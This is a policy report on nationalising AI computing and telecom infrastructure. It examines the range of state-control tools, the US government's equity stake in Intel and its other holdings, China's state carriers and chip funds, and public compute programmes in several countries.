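# Nationalising computing and telecom infrastructure in response to AI competition

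## What does it mean to nationalise computing and telecom infrastructure?

Nationalisation is the transfer of a private asset or company to state ownership, whether the state buys it or seizes it. Governments have nationalised railways, coal mines, telegraph lines and telephone companies. Competition over artificial intelligence has raised the question of whether they should also nationalise the factories that make AI chips, the data centres that house them, and the cables and networks that carry data in and out. Governments also have many weaker tools, and much of the argument is about whether those amount to nationalisation or make it unnecessary. This report uses "nationalisation" only for transfers of ownership, and "state control" for any power a government has to decide how companies use an asset, whether or not it owns the asset.

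### The physical layers

AI depends on a physical supply chain whose parts belong to different companies, often in different countries. The chain starts with chips, and the World Economic Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026) describes how few firms their production depends on. Nvidia, an American company, dominates the design of graphics processors, the chips that do most AI work. The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company makes more than 90% of the advanced ones. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits onto silicon. No country is home to all three companies, so no government could nationalise the whole chain by itself.

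The chips go into data centres, large buildings that need a lot of power and cooling. A site for training AI may need at least 200 acres, according to the World Economic Forum, and the largest AI facilities may use as much water in a day as a city of 50,000 people. In many places, electricity limits construction more than land or water does. Data centres of all kinds used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026), and the agency expects them to use 950 by 2030, or about 3% of world demand. Grid connections are so slow that some American developers are building their own gas-fired plants, but turbines are also scarce after orders rose 70% in 2025. Grid operators therefore already have some influence over who can build data centres.

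Cloud operators fill data centres with chips and rent out the computing time. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Compute is the processing capacity, mostly specialised chips in data centres, that trains and runs AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the best-known AI developers, rent nearly all their hardware, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). A government that took over OpenAI would therefore get its models and rental contracts, but hardly any chips. Taking over a cloud operator's data centres would give the government the chips, but also the computing work of every bank, hospital and shop that rents space there.

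None of this is much use without connections. Access networks, such as mobile masts and the lines into homes and offices, join users to the wider system. Backbone fibre runs overland between cities and data centres. Undersea cables join the continents. They carry more than 99% of global data traffic, according to a figure from the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, cited in CADE's *International advisory body approves report on submarine cable resilience* (2026), though this presumably counts only traffic between countries. The ITU (2026) counts about 500 cables spanning more than 1.7 million kilometres. TeleGeography, a research firm, counts 596 systems in service, with 96 cables landing in the United States. Many countries, especially small islands, depend on a handful of cables, and repairs now take longer, according to a report the ITU published in July 2026.

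Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, needs these layers for both training and running models. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called the model's weights, using an enormous body of data. Thousands of chips must work together and exchange results throughout, so the links inside a data centre matter almost as much as the chips. Running the finished model takes more compute for every question a user asks. Epoch AI found that in 2025 OpenAI used about half its compute for research and training and half for serving users. The power capacity of OpenAI's fleet grew from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later, enough for roughly 1.5 million American homes. A developer that lost its cloud contracts could keep its weights and still be unable to train a successor or serve its customers.

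States compete over infrastructure because there is too little of it, most of it stands in one country, and suppliers can cut others off. Since 2022, 72% of AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Export controls and sanctions have shown other governments that a decision made abroad can cut off their access. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) starts its case for local control from this risk. Money does not quickly solve the problem, as the IEA expects a shortage of the fast memory that AI chips need to last until at least the end of 2027. It also notes that attackers have already targeted data centres in conflict zones.

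### The degrees of state control

A government has many options between leaving these assets alone and owning them. From light to heavy, they run roughly as follows.

1. Designation as critical infrastructure: the government lists an asset as essential and attaches security or reporting duties, while the owner goes on running it.
2. Priority orders: the government's orders go ahead of other customers' orders, and the government pays for what it gets.
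3. Golden share: a special share lets the government veto listed decisions, such as a sale to a foreign buyer.
4. Minority equity stake: the state holds part of the company, with or without votes.
5. State-built capacity: the state pays for a new data centre, factory or network and owns it from the start.
6. Requisition: the state takes temporary use or control, usually in an emergency, and the owner keeps title.
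7. Full ownership: the state buys or seizes the whole asset.

This order is only rough, because a requisition takes far more from an owner than a minority stake does but is temporary. When the government builds its own capacity, it becomes an owner without any transfer from an existing one, so this is public ownership but not, strictly, nationalisation.

### Profit, decision and loss

Ownership combines the right to the profits, the right to make decisions, and liability for the losses. A state can hold any one of these without the others. For example, a hypothetical company might build a data centre for $1 billion, $800 million of it borrowed.

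Suppose the state supplies the land for a company's site in return for 5% of the profits. In a year when the company earns $100 million, the state collects $5 million. It has no vote, and it owes the lenders nothing if the company fails. If the state holds a golden share instead, it can block a sale to a foreign buyer, but it earns nothing and has no liability to the lenders. If it instead guarantees the company's $800 million loan, it has no income and no vote, and if the company collapses and the site sells for only $500 million, the state must pay the lenders the remaining $300 million.

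Ownership is a bundle of rights, and the stated purpose of a proposed nationalisation often requires only one of them. A government that wants the public to share in the earnings from AI could hold non-voting shares. If it wants the army or hospitals served first, a priority order may be enough. Full ownership adds what economists call residual control rights, meaning the right to decide whatever no contract or law has settled in advance.

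The right to decide is also the hardest of the three to assign, because more than one state can claim it. International law lets a state claim jurisdiction over what happens on its territory and over what its nationals, including companies, do abroad. Norway and the United States may therefore both claim jurisdiction over a data centre in Norway run by an American firm.

*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) uses public information up to the third quarter of 2024 to examine who operates 775 existing and planned data centre projects in 123 countries outside the United States. American companies operated only 18% of the projects but 48% by investment value, and 56% by value of those with reported AI uses. Chinese companies operated 5% by value, probably an underestimate because projects in China are poorly documented.

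The numbers are approximate because Richardson and colleagues used investment as a stand-in for compute and could not identify an operator for 53% of the projects, which hold 36% of the value. Whether a legal claim gives a government control also depends on enforcement, the company's cooperation and existing treaties. Still, the finding undermines the common assumption that a government controls a data centre if it gets it built at home. Public money can pay for a data centre that a foreign company operates under foreign law.

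It also explains why people disagree about "sovereign compute", roughly the compute that a state can direct under its own law. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* uses an operational test, which is whether local people can observe the system, make decisions about it and carry them out within local limits. *Sovereign AI* (Singh and Sengupta, 2025) sets a longer list of requirements, including ownership of data centres and chip fabrication, but concludes that no country can meet it in full and that sovereignty is a matter of degree. The World Economic Forum also calls self-sufficiency unrealistic for most economies, and describes a spectrum from shared facilities with trusted partners to extensive domestic ownership. Almost every state falls short of the longer list, and buying a few data centres would not change that. But a state could pass the operational test without owning anything if it had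 the right contracts and enough skilled staff.

### Soft nationalisation

The American debate has mostly been about AI developers and only secondarily about their hardware. In mid-2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* that the US government would bring frontier AI into a single state-led effort modelled on the Manhattan Project. Cheng and Katzke (2024), in *Soft Nationalization*, thought this unlikely. They expected, but did not recommend, that Washington would increase its control gradually through a changing mix of policies and turn to total nationalisation only as a last resort.

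Cheng and Katzke gave several reasons. American policymakers tend to credit private competition for the country's lead in AI and would fear losing it. Size was another obstacle. Microsoft, Google and Meta were each worth more than $1 trillion, with AI laboratories closely integrated with the rest of the business, and Nvidia was worth about $3 trillion. Cheng and Katzke could see no feasible way, legally or financially, for the government to acquire all of a company that size. Their main reason, though, was that the government could get the particular kinds of control it wanted, such as over weapons uses or which foreigners had access to the technology, without owning the companies.

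The forecast sorted the available levers into thirteen groups, and those for compute range from light to heavy state control. With the lightest, companies report what chips and clusters they have. Stronger levers include export bans, caps on how much compute one project may use, permits for buying advanced chips, and a central body that allocates capacity. With the strongest, the state takes over some or all of the major clusters. So the forecast left room for nationalised infrastructure, even with the developers still in private hands.

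The argument about cost seems weaker than the argument about need. Cost would deter a government that sees AI as an important industry, but one that believed it faced a catastrophe might well nationalise anyway. Cheng and Katzke partly concede this in an illustrative scenario set in 2035, in which the United States buys out a biotechnology start-up whose AI has made lethal viruses easy to design. The argument about need holds only while companies comply and officials can see what they are doing. The label also stretches the word "nationalisation" when it covers the mildest measures, such as one-off contracts and incident reports, which are ordinary dealings between a government and an industry.

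Infrastructure also differs from a laboratory in that a government can keep the chips it seizes, while a laboratory's researchers may resign after a takeover. But chips become outdated quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, so a government that seized today's clusters and bought nothing more would soon hold a small part of total AI computing power.

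The forecast dates from August 2024, before the US government took a stake in the chip maker Intel. Two years later, Paul Triolo's essay in The Cairo Review, *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, argued that the word "nationalisation" obscures as much as it explains. Triolo asks who has custody of the most capable systems, who may release them, who gets access, and who has final authority. Seizing a company is then the most extreme form of state control. Triolo expects the United States to increase its control in stages: the government first demands to see what developers are doing, then sets conditions on what they may train and release, and then draws them into its own operations. Control of infrastructure belongs to that last stage, when the state directs computing capacity and decides who gets hardware and power first. A takeover becomes a serious option only if all this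 fails, or after a crisis.

Triolo's version improves on the older one because it covers decisions directly, without inferring them from who holds the shares. It also leaves room for the companies that own the data centres, which can see things that the government cannot and can refuse service. A contest between state and developer overlooks them. In 2026 the US government temporarily restricted access to Fable 5, an Anthropic model. Amazon's cloud business had alerted officials to a possible way around the model's safeguards, according to public reporting cited by The Cairo Review.

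The approach doesn't address who collects the profits or who covers the losses, which can matter a great deal when the asset is a data centre with a billion-dollar loan. But it does explain why a government with extensive control over companies might not take ownership of them. China's government has more power over its technology companies than the US government has over American ones, and Triolo argues that this gives it less need to take them over. It can already steer them through licences, procurement, the allocation of compute and Communist Party channels, and a formal seizure might drive away the engineers it depends on.

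## How far has the United States gone?

Until 2025 the US government mostly supported chip makers without taking stakes in them. Earlier administrations offered subsidies, grants and loans under the same laws that the Trump administration now cites for buying shares, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The largest chip programme, the CHIPS Act of 2022, authorised nearly $53 billion, and its largest beneficiary was Intel, an American processor designer and manufacturer. In August 2025 the government took shares in Intel in exchange for grants it had awarded but not yet paid. By December 2026 it held stakes in 41 companies, and President Trump was talking about adding Nvidia.

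### How Intel's grants became shares

Intel had won two awards. In November 2024 the Commerce Department agreed to pay it up to $7.8 billion towards factories in Arizona, New Mexico, Ohio and Oregon, and to release the money as Intel reached agreed milestones. If Intel missed a completion deadline, the department could suspend payments or cancel part of the award. The other award, about $3 billion, was for Secure Enclave, a programme to make chips for defence and intelligence agencies. By the end of June 2025 Intel had received $2.2 billion and applied for another $850 million, according to *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint* (Paisner, 2026), an Intel shareholder's lawsuit.

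Intel needed the money because it had lost about $19 billion in 2024 and had largely missed the boom in AI chips. In July 2025 its new chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said the company would slow construction in Ohio to match demand.

In March 2025 Trump told Congress that the CHIPS Act was "a horrible, horrible thing", and he set up an office in the Commerce Department to negotiate better terms for its grants. On 7 August he called for Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over his business ties to China. Tan went to the White House four days later, and Trump afterwards told reporters that he had asked Tan at the meeting for 10% of Intel. Intel's board discussed the demand on 14 and 20 August and approved a deal on the 22nd.

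Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made the case for the deal on CNBC. He said the Biden administration had already committed the money, so the government would pay it and get equity in return (Michigan Public, *Intel will give the U.S. government a 10% stake, Trump says*, 2025).

### The terms of the deal

Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing to the US securities regulator, reports that the government agreed to pay $8.87 billion in return for up to 433,323,000 shares, or 9.9% of the company, at about $20.47 a share. The payment combined $5.695 billion left on the factory award with $3.175 billion for Secure Enclave. Trump valued the shares at about $11 billion, or roughly $25 each.

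The Commerce Department got 274.6 million of the shares when the deal closed on 27 August. The other 158.7 million went into escrow, where a third party holds them until the government makes its Secure Enclave payments to Intel. If some of those payments are never made, for whatever reason, the government still gets half of the shares left in escrow and Intel cancels the rest. If the government paid nothing for Secure Enclave, it would still get about 79 million of the escrowed shares.

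The government also received five-year warrants, which give it the right to buy another 240.5 million shares at $20 each. It can use them only if Intel's stake in its foundry business, the part that manufactures chips, falls below 51%. Fortune (2026) put the value of the government's existing stake at $42 billion in July 2026, which implies a share price of about $97. At that price, using the warrants would gain the government about $18.5 billion at the expense of the other shareholders. This discourages Intel from selling its factories, but unlike a golden share, the warrants can't block a sale.

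On ordinary votes, the Commerce Department must support the nominees and proposals of Intel's board and vote against any that the board doesn't recommend. Intel described the stake as "passive ownership", with no board seat and no rights to govern the company or see inside information. Trump, however, said that the United States "now fully owns and controls 10%" of Intel, as quoted in eNCA's *Trump, Intel announce deal giving US a 10% stake in chipmaker*.

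Intel's description is closer to the contract, although it leaves out how broad the exceptions are. Commerce may vote as it likes on anything that would breach the deal, make it harder for Intel to comply, or materially harm Intel's relationship with the US government. Since the government is one party to that relationship, it has a lot of room to argue that a vote falls under the last exception. In a routine board election, though, the deal gives the directors a reliable block of nearly 10% of the votes. Intel acknowledged that this reduces its other shareholders' influence.

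The government also gave up conditions. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) of 27 August lists what Commerce removed from the original factory award:

- the construction milestones that Intel had to reach before each payment
- the government's right to a share of a project's cash flow above set thresholds
- workforce requirements beyond those in existing law

Some limits on Intel remain. It may not spend CHIPS Act money on dividends or share buybacks, and it faces restrictions on expanding chip production in certain foreign countries, doing joint research with certain foreign entities, and passing control of the company to prohibited buyers. If it breaches these terms, it could have to repay some or all of the award.

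The government therefore gained a financial asset but lost much of its say over what Intel builds. Under the old contract, officials could withhold money if a factory ran late. As a shareholder that must normally side with the board, the government has no comparable power. Some limits on Intel survived, but the conditions that tied the money to finished factories were removed. The objection in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), that Intel had got billions of dollars "with no meaningful strings attached", is therefore overstated but correct about the factory conditions.

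Intel also warned investors that having the US government as a large shareholder could expose it to foreign subsidy laws and other restrictions. Sales outside the United States brought in 76% of its revenue in 2024. A government that takes a stake to strengthen a national champion may therefore make it harder for the company to sell abroad. Intel added that other governments might want shares in place of grants, and that a court, Congress or a later administration might find the deal unauthorised.

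### How the two sides set the terms

Court documents unsealed in the shareholder's lawsuit describe an August 2025 call between David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer, and Intel's chief financial officer. According to Intel's notes, Shapiro warned against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation" and said the president expected to announce a deal on these terms that Friday. *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026) relays these details from a WIRED investigation.

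According to a summary of the call given to the directors, Shapiro accepted that the board could refuse, but said that "rejection will have consequences" that he could not predict. *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder* (Primack, 2026) reports that he also advised Intel to consider the benefits of having a friend in the administration, including what the administration could do for it with customers. The board's minutes record that the economic terms were "not, in their current form, attractive to the company". Two days later the directors approved the deal.

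Intel rejects the claim that its board gave in to extortion. Its lawyers argue that the board negotiated and won better terms, including the immediate release of the grants. Intel received the full $5.695 billion at closing. It had applied for only $850 million of that by the end of June, so roughly $4.8 billion came early and without milestones. That had some value to a company that was slowing down its Ohio project, so Trump's boast that the United States paid nothing for the shares is misleading. But the government still took shares in return for money it had already promised as a grant.

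The notes are fairly strong evidence of pressure, because Intel's own staff wrote them for the company's use. But the full meeting notes remain under seal at Intel's request, and neither the White House nor the Commerce Department responded to WIRED, so Shapiro's account of the call is missing. It is unclear how far the final terms differed from the first demand.

The government owned no shares yet, so its leverage seems to have come from grants it had not yet paid, the president's public demand for the chief executive's removal, and the prospect that it would help or hurt the company with customers. A government that wanted something other than equity would have had the same leverage.

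The relationship since then has been closer than "passive" suggests. Before Intel announced a $15 billion share sale in August 2026, Tan called Lutnick, who approved of the idea, according to Semafor's *Lip-Bu Tan sought US blessing for Intel’s stock sale* (2026). The sale, which later grew to $20 billion, would dilute the government's holding, and the government chose not to buy. A chief executive might well call any investor of that size, but the government also writes export rules and awards defence contracts.

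### The federal portfolio

Intel was the first of many companies in which the government took a stake. In December 2025 the Commerce Department announced a plan to give xLight, a start-up developing lasers for chip-making machines, up to $150 million in CHIPS Act money in return for $150 million of equity, according to the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank. On 21 May 2026 the government took stakes in nine quantum computing companies, according to *The US Government Is Now a Shareholder in 26 Companies* (Moe On Margin, 2026), an investment newsletter.

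The total has risen quickly since. Fortune counted 30 deals worth about $26.7 billion in July, and *Trump Administration's Equity Portfolio Reaches 34 Deals* (Smitson, 2026) counted 34 by 2 October. *The Invisible Hand Wasn’t Meant to Be Held by the State* (Klaassen, 2026) counted 40 companies on 19 November, and CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* counted 41 by 1 December. These figures aren't exactly comparable, because some trackers count deals and others count companies. Fortune found no consolidated public record of the holdings, though the Cato Institute's *Government Ownership Dashboard* tries to provide one by tracking each announced deal and its terms.

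Only part of the portfolio is in computing. Intel and xLight belong to the chip supply chain. The quantum companies are building a kind of computer that AI developers do not use to train their leading models. Many of the other holdings are in minerals, nuclear energy and steel, including a $400 million investment in the rare-earth miner MP Materials and a golden share in U.S. Steel, a condition of the company's sale to Japan's Nippon Steel. Some of these matter to AI indirectly, since data centres need power and chip makers need materials. Neither Klaassen's list of the main sectors nor the New York Times's list from July includes cloud computing or telecom networks.

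Intel is by far the largest of the computing investments and accounts for about a third of the money in Fortune's total. The stake makes more sense as a bet on a future American alternative to chip factories in Taiwan than as a way to control AI compute, since other companies design, make and own most AI chips.

Klaassen argues that the government's stakes in companies differ from past bailouts because they are bids for control without an exit strategy. The point about exit is fair in Intel's case, since Intel's filing mentions no date by which the Commerce Department must sell its shares. The department had to hold them for a year and may now sell them only through broadly syndicated offerings, in which a group of banks places the shares with many investors. The claim about control fits U.S. Steel, where the government holds a golden share, better than Intel, where it promised to vote with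 the board on most matters.

### Would Nvidia be next?

Trump said on 24 November 2026 that he had considered having the government own part of Nvidia, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Raises Prospect of U.S. Government Ownership in Nvidia* (2026). A week later, senior White House officials told the news site Semafor that people should take the remarks seriously. As of 1 December, Trump had not raised the idea with Nvidia, and nobody had disclosed a size, price or timetable for a stake, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Weighs U.S. Government Stake in Nvidia After Intel Deal* (2026).

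The Intel deal would be hard to repeat with a company of Nvidia's size. Even at Nvidia's 2024 value of about $3 trillion, a 9.9% stake would be worth nearly $300 billion, around eleven times what the government had invested in all its deals by July 2026. Converting grants into shares could hardly cover that, since the whole CHIPS Act authorised less than a fifth as much. The government would have to find new money, accept a much smaller stake, or get Nvidia to give it shares in exchange for something else it can give or withhold.

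Primack thinks the last of these is possible. He sees a different sort of leverage over Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and writes that Trump has already shown he can bully the company's board. But members of both parties in Congress are frustrated with Huang and the White House. On 1 December, House members accused Huang of being evasive in closed-door testimony, and the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, threatened to subpoena Lutnick before Lutnick agreed to testify.

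Nvidia is much more central to AI than Intel, but a government stake in it on the same passive terms as the Intel stake wouldn't let officials decide which customers get chips first. The government would collect a share of the profits from the AI boom and gain a financial interest in Nvidia's sales, including those restricted by US export rules.

### Shares in the AI developers

*Trump Takes Equity Stakes in Dozens of Firms* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes a July New York Times report that AI executives were "increasingly wondering if they will be next". Two plans would extend public ownership to their companies. OpenAI has offered a 5% stake through a public wealth fund. Senator Bernie Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would make companies pay a one-time 50% levy in shares.

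In both plans a fund would hold the shares for the public, so they differ mainly in scale. If a developer paid out $10 billion in dividends in a year, a 5% holding would bring the fund $500 million and a 50% holding $5 billion. The fund would also gain or lose with the value of the company, and it might wait a long time for any dividends because AI developers are spending heavily on compute.

The difference in power could be even greater. A fund with 5% of the votes can be outvoted on everything, while one with half of them could block any decision that needs a majority and would need very little support from other shareholders to choose the directors. A 50% levy comes close to nationalisation if the shares carry full votes and an official casts them, but it is closer to a very large tax if the shares carry no votes.

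Neither plan has transferred any shares so far. OpenAI's is an offer, and Sanders's is a bill that Congress has not passed.

### Control without shares

Some of the government's strongest interventions in 2026 involved no ownership. In the middle of the year, it delayed the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and briefly imposed export controls on models from Anthropic. While they lasted, these measures let the government control who could use a company's product and when, which its Intel shares do not. The government also didn't have to buy anything or take on a share of any losses.

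A November 2026 proposal would apply the same approach to AI data centres by stopping American companies from building them abroad. This could affect a lot of construction, since American companies operated nearly half, by value, of the foreign projects Richardson and colleagues examined. The companies would still own their chips and keep their profits, but the US government would decide which country the chips go to.

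The measures fall at different points on the scale of state control:

| Measure | Form of state control | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Intel shares | Minority equity stake, with votes mostly tied to the board | In force |
| Intel warrants | Financial deterrent to selling the factories, similar in aim to a golden share | In force until August 2030 |
| Nvidia stake | Minority equity stake | Idea only, with no terms |
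| OpenAI's 5% | Minority equity stake through a public fund | Offer |
| Sanders's 50% levy | Anything from a passive holding to near-control, depending on votes | Bill |
| GPT-5.6 delay and Anthropic export controls | Temporary control of release and access, without ownership | Ended |
| Limit on overseas data centres | Control of location, without ownership | Proposal |

None of these is a full takeover. Sanders's bill would come closest, but only if the shares carried votes. Of the measures Washington has carried out, the holds on AI models most directly overrode a company's decisions, and Washington didn't need to own any shares to impose them.

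## Which data centres, chip makers and networks do other states own?

China's government probably owns more computing and telecom infrastructure than any other, mainly through its state telecom carriers. Most other governments own much less. Some have paid for supercomputers, some subsidise private data centres, and several have bought stakes in telecom and cable companies for reasons largely unrelated to AI. Outside China, nearly all publicly funded AI compute uses American-designed chips, so a state that owns a data centre usually still depends on American suppliers and US export rules.

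### China's carriers and chip funds

China Telecom, China Mobile and China Unicom provide nearly all of China's phone and internet connections. They own backbone fibre, many of the data centres along it, and cloud businesses that rent out computing time. The central government is their controlling shareholder and the Communist Party picks their top executives, so officials can steer what the companies build without buying anything more. Private companies such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance also run large data centres.

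In February 2022 China's government launched a plan known as "East Data, West Computing". Most of the country's internet users live in the east, where land and power are expensive. The west has plenty of both, including wind and solar power. The plan named eight regional computing hubs, including Inner Mongolia, Gansu, Ningxia and Guizhou. The carriers build many of the data centres there and the fibre between them.

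Distance limits what the western sites can do. A signal takes about 10 milliseconds to cross 2,000 kilometres of fibre, so a round trip takes about 20. That is too slow for some financial trading and industrial control. The delay hardly matters for backups and other work that can wait, or for training an AI model, where the heaviest traffic runs between chips inside the same site.

State ownership made these sites easier to build than to fill. Local governments rushed to build AI data centres in 2023 and 2024, and Reuters reported in July 2025 that many ran at only 20% to 30% of capacity. By then, officials were planning a national network, with the carriers' help, to sell the idle computing time. The amount of compute a state has paid for can therefore be a poor guide to how much AI developers use.

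The Chinese state invests in chip makers mainly through the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, usually called the Big Fund. The government and state-owned investors set up its first phase in 2014 with about 139 billion yuan, a second in 2019 with about 204 billion, and a third in 2024 with 344 billion. The total is roughly $100 billion at 2026 exchange rates, or nearly twice what the US CHIPS Act authorised. The fund buys shares in companies such as SMIC, China's largest contract chip manufacturer, usually alongside other state investors and private shareholders.

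Both programmes predate the current AI race. China created the Big Fund to reduce its dependence on imported chips of every kind, and the data centre plan came nine months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. AI became a much stronger reason for both after the United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022.

The state has also become the main source of money for Chinese technology start-ups. *How Beijing became China's biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (Chen, 2026) cites the data provider Zerone, which found that state-affiliated investors supplied more than 90% of the capital committed in China's private-equity market in 2025, up from just under 79% in 2021. The money comes through national funds, local investment vehicles, state-owned companies and privately managed funds. The figure measures who committed the money rather than who controls the companies,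 since a founder can take state money and still keep most of the votes.

Before DeepSeek, one of China's best-known AI developers, first raised outside money in June 2026, there was speculation that the Big Fund would lead the round. Instead, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, put in about 20 billion of the roughly 50 billion yuan, according to Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*. The round valued the company at about 400 billion yuan, so if everyone paid the same price, all the other investors together got only about 7.5% of it.

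State investors were more clearly involved in DeepSeek's second funding round that autumn. The round included "some of the country's most powerful state-backed institutions" (The Information, *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*), and company records list China Mobile and China Telecom among the investors (Yicai Global, *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*). DeepSeek had not published details of the round by 20 November, so the size of the carriers' holdings is unclear. Both sides have a commercial as well as a political reason for the deal, because the carriers own data centres and DeepSeek needs computing power. Nothing so far suggests that the state has taken over DeepSeek.

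### Public compute in Britain, Germany, India and Abu Dhabi

In July 2025 the British government said it would spend up to £2 billion on public compute by 2030. Part of the money goes to a new national supercomputer in Edinburgh and part to the AI Research Resource, a group of publicly funded supercomputers that the government wants to make 20 times more powerful. Researchers and small companies can apply for time on the machines.

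The largest so far is Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol, which cost £225 million and has 5,448 Nvidia chips. It draws about 5 megawatts, while OpenAI's fleet had nearly 400 times that capacity at the end of 2025. Machines this size are very useful to academics, who otherwise struggle to get chips, but couldn't keep a leading developer running if its cloud suppliers withdrew.

Britain is also trying to create a market for chips designed at home. In November 2025 the government offered to spend up to £100 million as a first customer for British AI hardware start-ups, buying their products once they meet an agreed standard. It followed this with an AI hardware plan in 2026. The purchases would be ordinary procurement, so the state would own the chips but not the start-ups.

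Three cases from elsewhere divide ownership, operation and chip supply in different ways.

| Site | Owner | Operator | Designer of the AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| JUPITER supercomputer, Germany | EuroHPC, a joint body of the EU and European states | Jülich Supercomputing Centre, part of a public research institute | Nvidia |
| Yotta data centre near Mumbai, India | Yotta, a private Indian company | Yotta | Nvidia |
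| Stargate UAE, Abu Dhabi | G42, an Emirati company with close ties to the state | OpenAI and Oracle | Nvidia |

JUPITER is the most public of the three. EuroHPC paid half of the roughly €500 million cost, and the German federal government and the state of North Rhine-Westphalia paid the rest. European public bodies decide who uses it and for what. But it runs on about 24,000 Nvidia chips, and no European company makes chips that could match them. A French-German group built the machine, and in 2025 France agreed to buy the French partner's supercomputer business, now called Bull, for up to €410 million. (France also nationalised an earlier Bull in 1982.) The purchase gives the French government a company that can assemble such machines but does not make AI chips.

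India's government mostly subsidises the use of compute and leaves private companies to own the hardware. Under the IndiaAI Mission, which it approved in 2024, cloud providers compete to offer the lowest hourly prices, and the government covers up to 40% of the cost for approved start-ups, researchers and public bodies. One provider, Yotta, offered nearly half of the roughly 18,700 chips in the first round. Subsidising use costs the state much less up front than building its own data centres, and Yotta bears the risk that its chips go out of date. However, the government controls the capacity only through its contracts.

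Stargate UAE will be much larger than the other two, with a planned capacity of 1 gigawatt on a site that may eventually reach 5 gigawatts. G42 is building it. The company's chairman is the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates, and its shareholders include Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state fund, so the Emirati government has a lot of influence over the project's owner. But American companies will operate the computing cluster, and the chips need US export licences. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department approved sales of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips, or their equivalent, to each of G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-owned company. The US government can slow the project's growth by withholding the next licence.

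All three programmes and Britain's are responses to AI competition. Of these governments, only those behind JUPITER and the British machines directly control who uses the compute, and those machines are small compared with what the American companies own.

### Who runs the data centres outside the United States

The table separates owners from operators, which is a common distinction. Richardson and colleagues reviewed 775 data centre projects outside the United States and found that American operators were behind 48% of the investment. They counted a company as an operator if it ran the site or provided cloud services there, but not if it only supplied money or hardware. To identify operators, they began with a list of well-known companies, such as Amazon's cloud business, Huawei and Orange, and checked by hand whether each one operated the project in question.

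Counting owners, funders and hardware suppliers as well as operators, American companies had a role in projects worth 68% of the total investment and 93% of the investment in AI projects, much more than they operated. Every AI project that disclosed its graphics processors used American designs. Domestic companies operated projects worth only 11% of the total investment, or 19% for AI projects. Even if they also operated every project without a known operator, their share of the total investment would still be less than half.

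The review also estimates how much of the world's compute the US government could claim jurisdiction over. Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, put the share of world capacity located in the United States at 54%. If American companies operate 48% of the remaining 46%, that adds about 22 points, bringing the total to 76%. Using the 56% figure for AI projects instead brings the total to about 80%.

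These estimates are less reliable than the finding about individual projects. Synergy's figure covers the very large data centres of the biggest cloud and internet companies, while the 48% is a share of announced investment, including in unbuilt sites. The search may also have favoured American companies. Richardson and colleagues started by asking an AI search tool about each country's "sovereign compute projects", including partnerships with large companies, and such partnerships get more press coverage than a local firm's new server hall.

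Another problem is that the review counts both data-centre landlords and cloud companies as operators. Its starting list includes Equinix, an American company that mostly rents out space and power to customers who bring their own machines. Such a landlord can cut off the electricity, but it usually can't read the data or see what the chips are doing, whereas a cloud company sometimes can. The review's figures therefore show where the US government might have a legal claim on a company, but are less useful for judging how much the company could do in response.

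The review's figure of about 53% for the share run by foreign companies seems to include Chinese companies operating inside China. Without them, the share is about 49%. The correction doesn't change the review's main conclusion that location alone doesn't determine who controls a data centre.

### What the CLOUD Act allows

The best-known reason for this is the CLOUD Act, an American law of 2018 that grew out of a dispute over emails Microsoft stored in Ireland. In 2013 US prosecutors got a warrant for the emails in a drugs investigation, and Microsoft refused to hand them over because they were stored abroad. An appeals court agreed with Microsoft in 2016. Congress then changed the law while the case was before the Supreme Court.

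Under the Act, a provider subject to US jurisdiction must produce data in its "possession, custody, or control" when it gets a valid warrant or other legal order, wherever it stores the data. For example, if a German hospital keeps its records in Frankfurt with an American cloud company, an American judge can order the company to hand over a suspect's records. European data protection law may forbid the transfer, in which case the company has to choose which law to break or ask a court to resolve the conflict. The Act gives providers a special procedure for challenging such orders, but only when the other country has an agreement with the United States. Britain and Australia have agreements in force.

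In June 2025 a French Senate inquiry asked a Microsoft legal director whether he could guarantee under oath that French citizens' data would never go to US authorities without France's agreement. He said he could not, but that this had never happened.

The CLOUD Act concerns access to data, usually for a criminal investigation, and gives the US government no power to take over foreign chips, redirect them or turn them off. This makes it narrower than many supporters of sovereign compute suggest. Customers can also encrypt their data and keep the keys, so the provider has nothing readable to hand over. That works well for stored files but less well for AI, because the chips normally have to decrypt a model and its data to use them.

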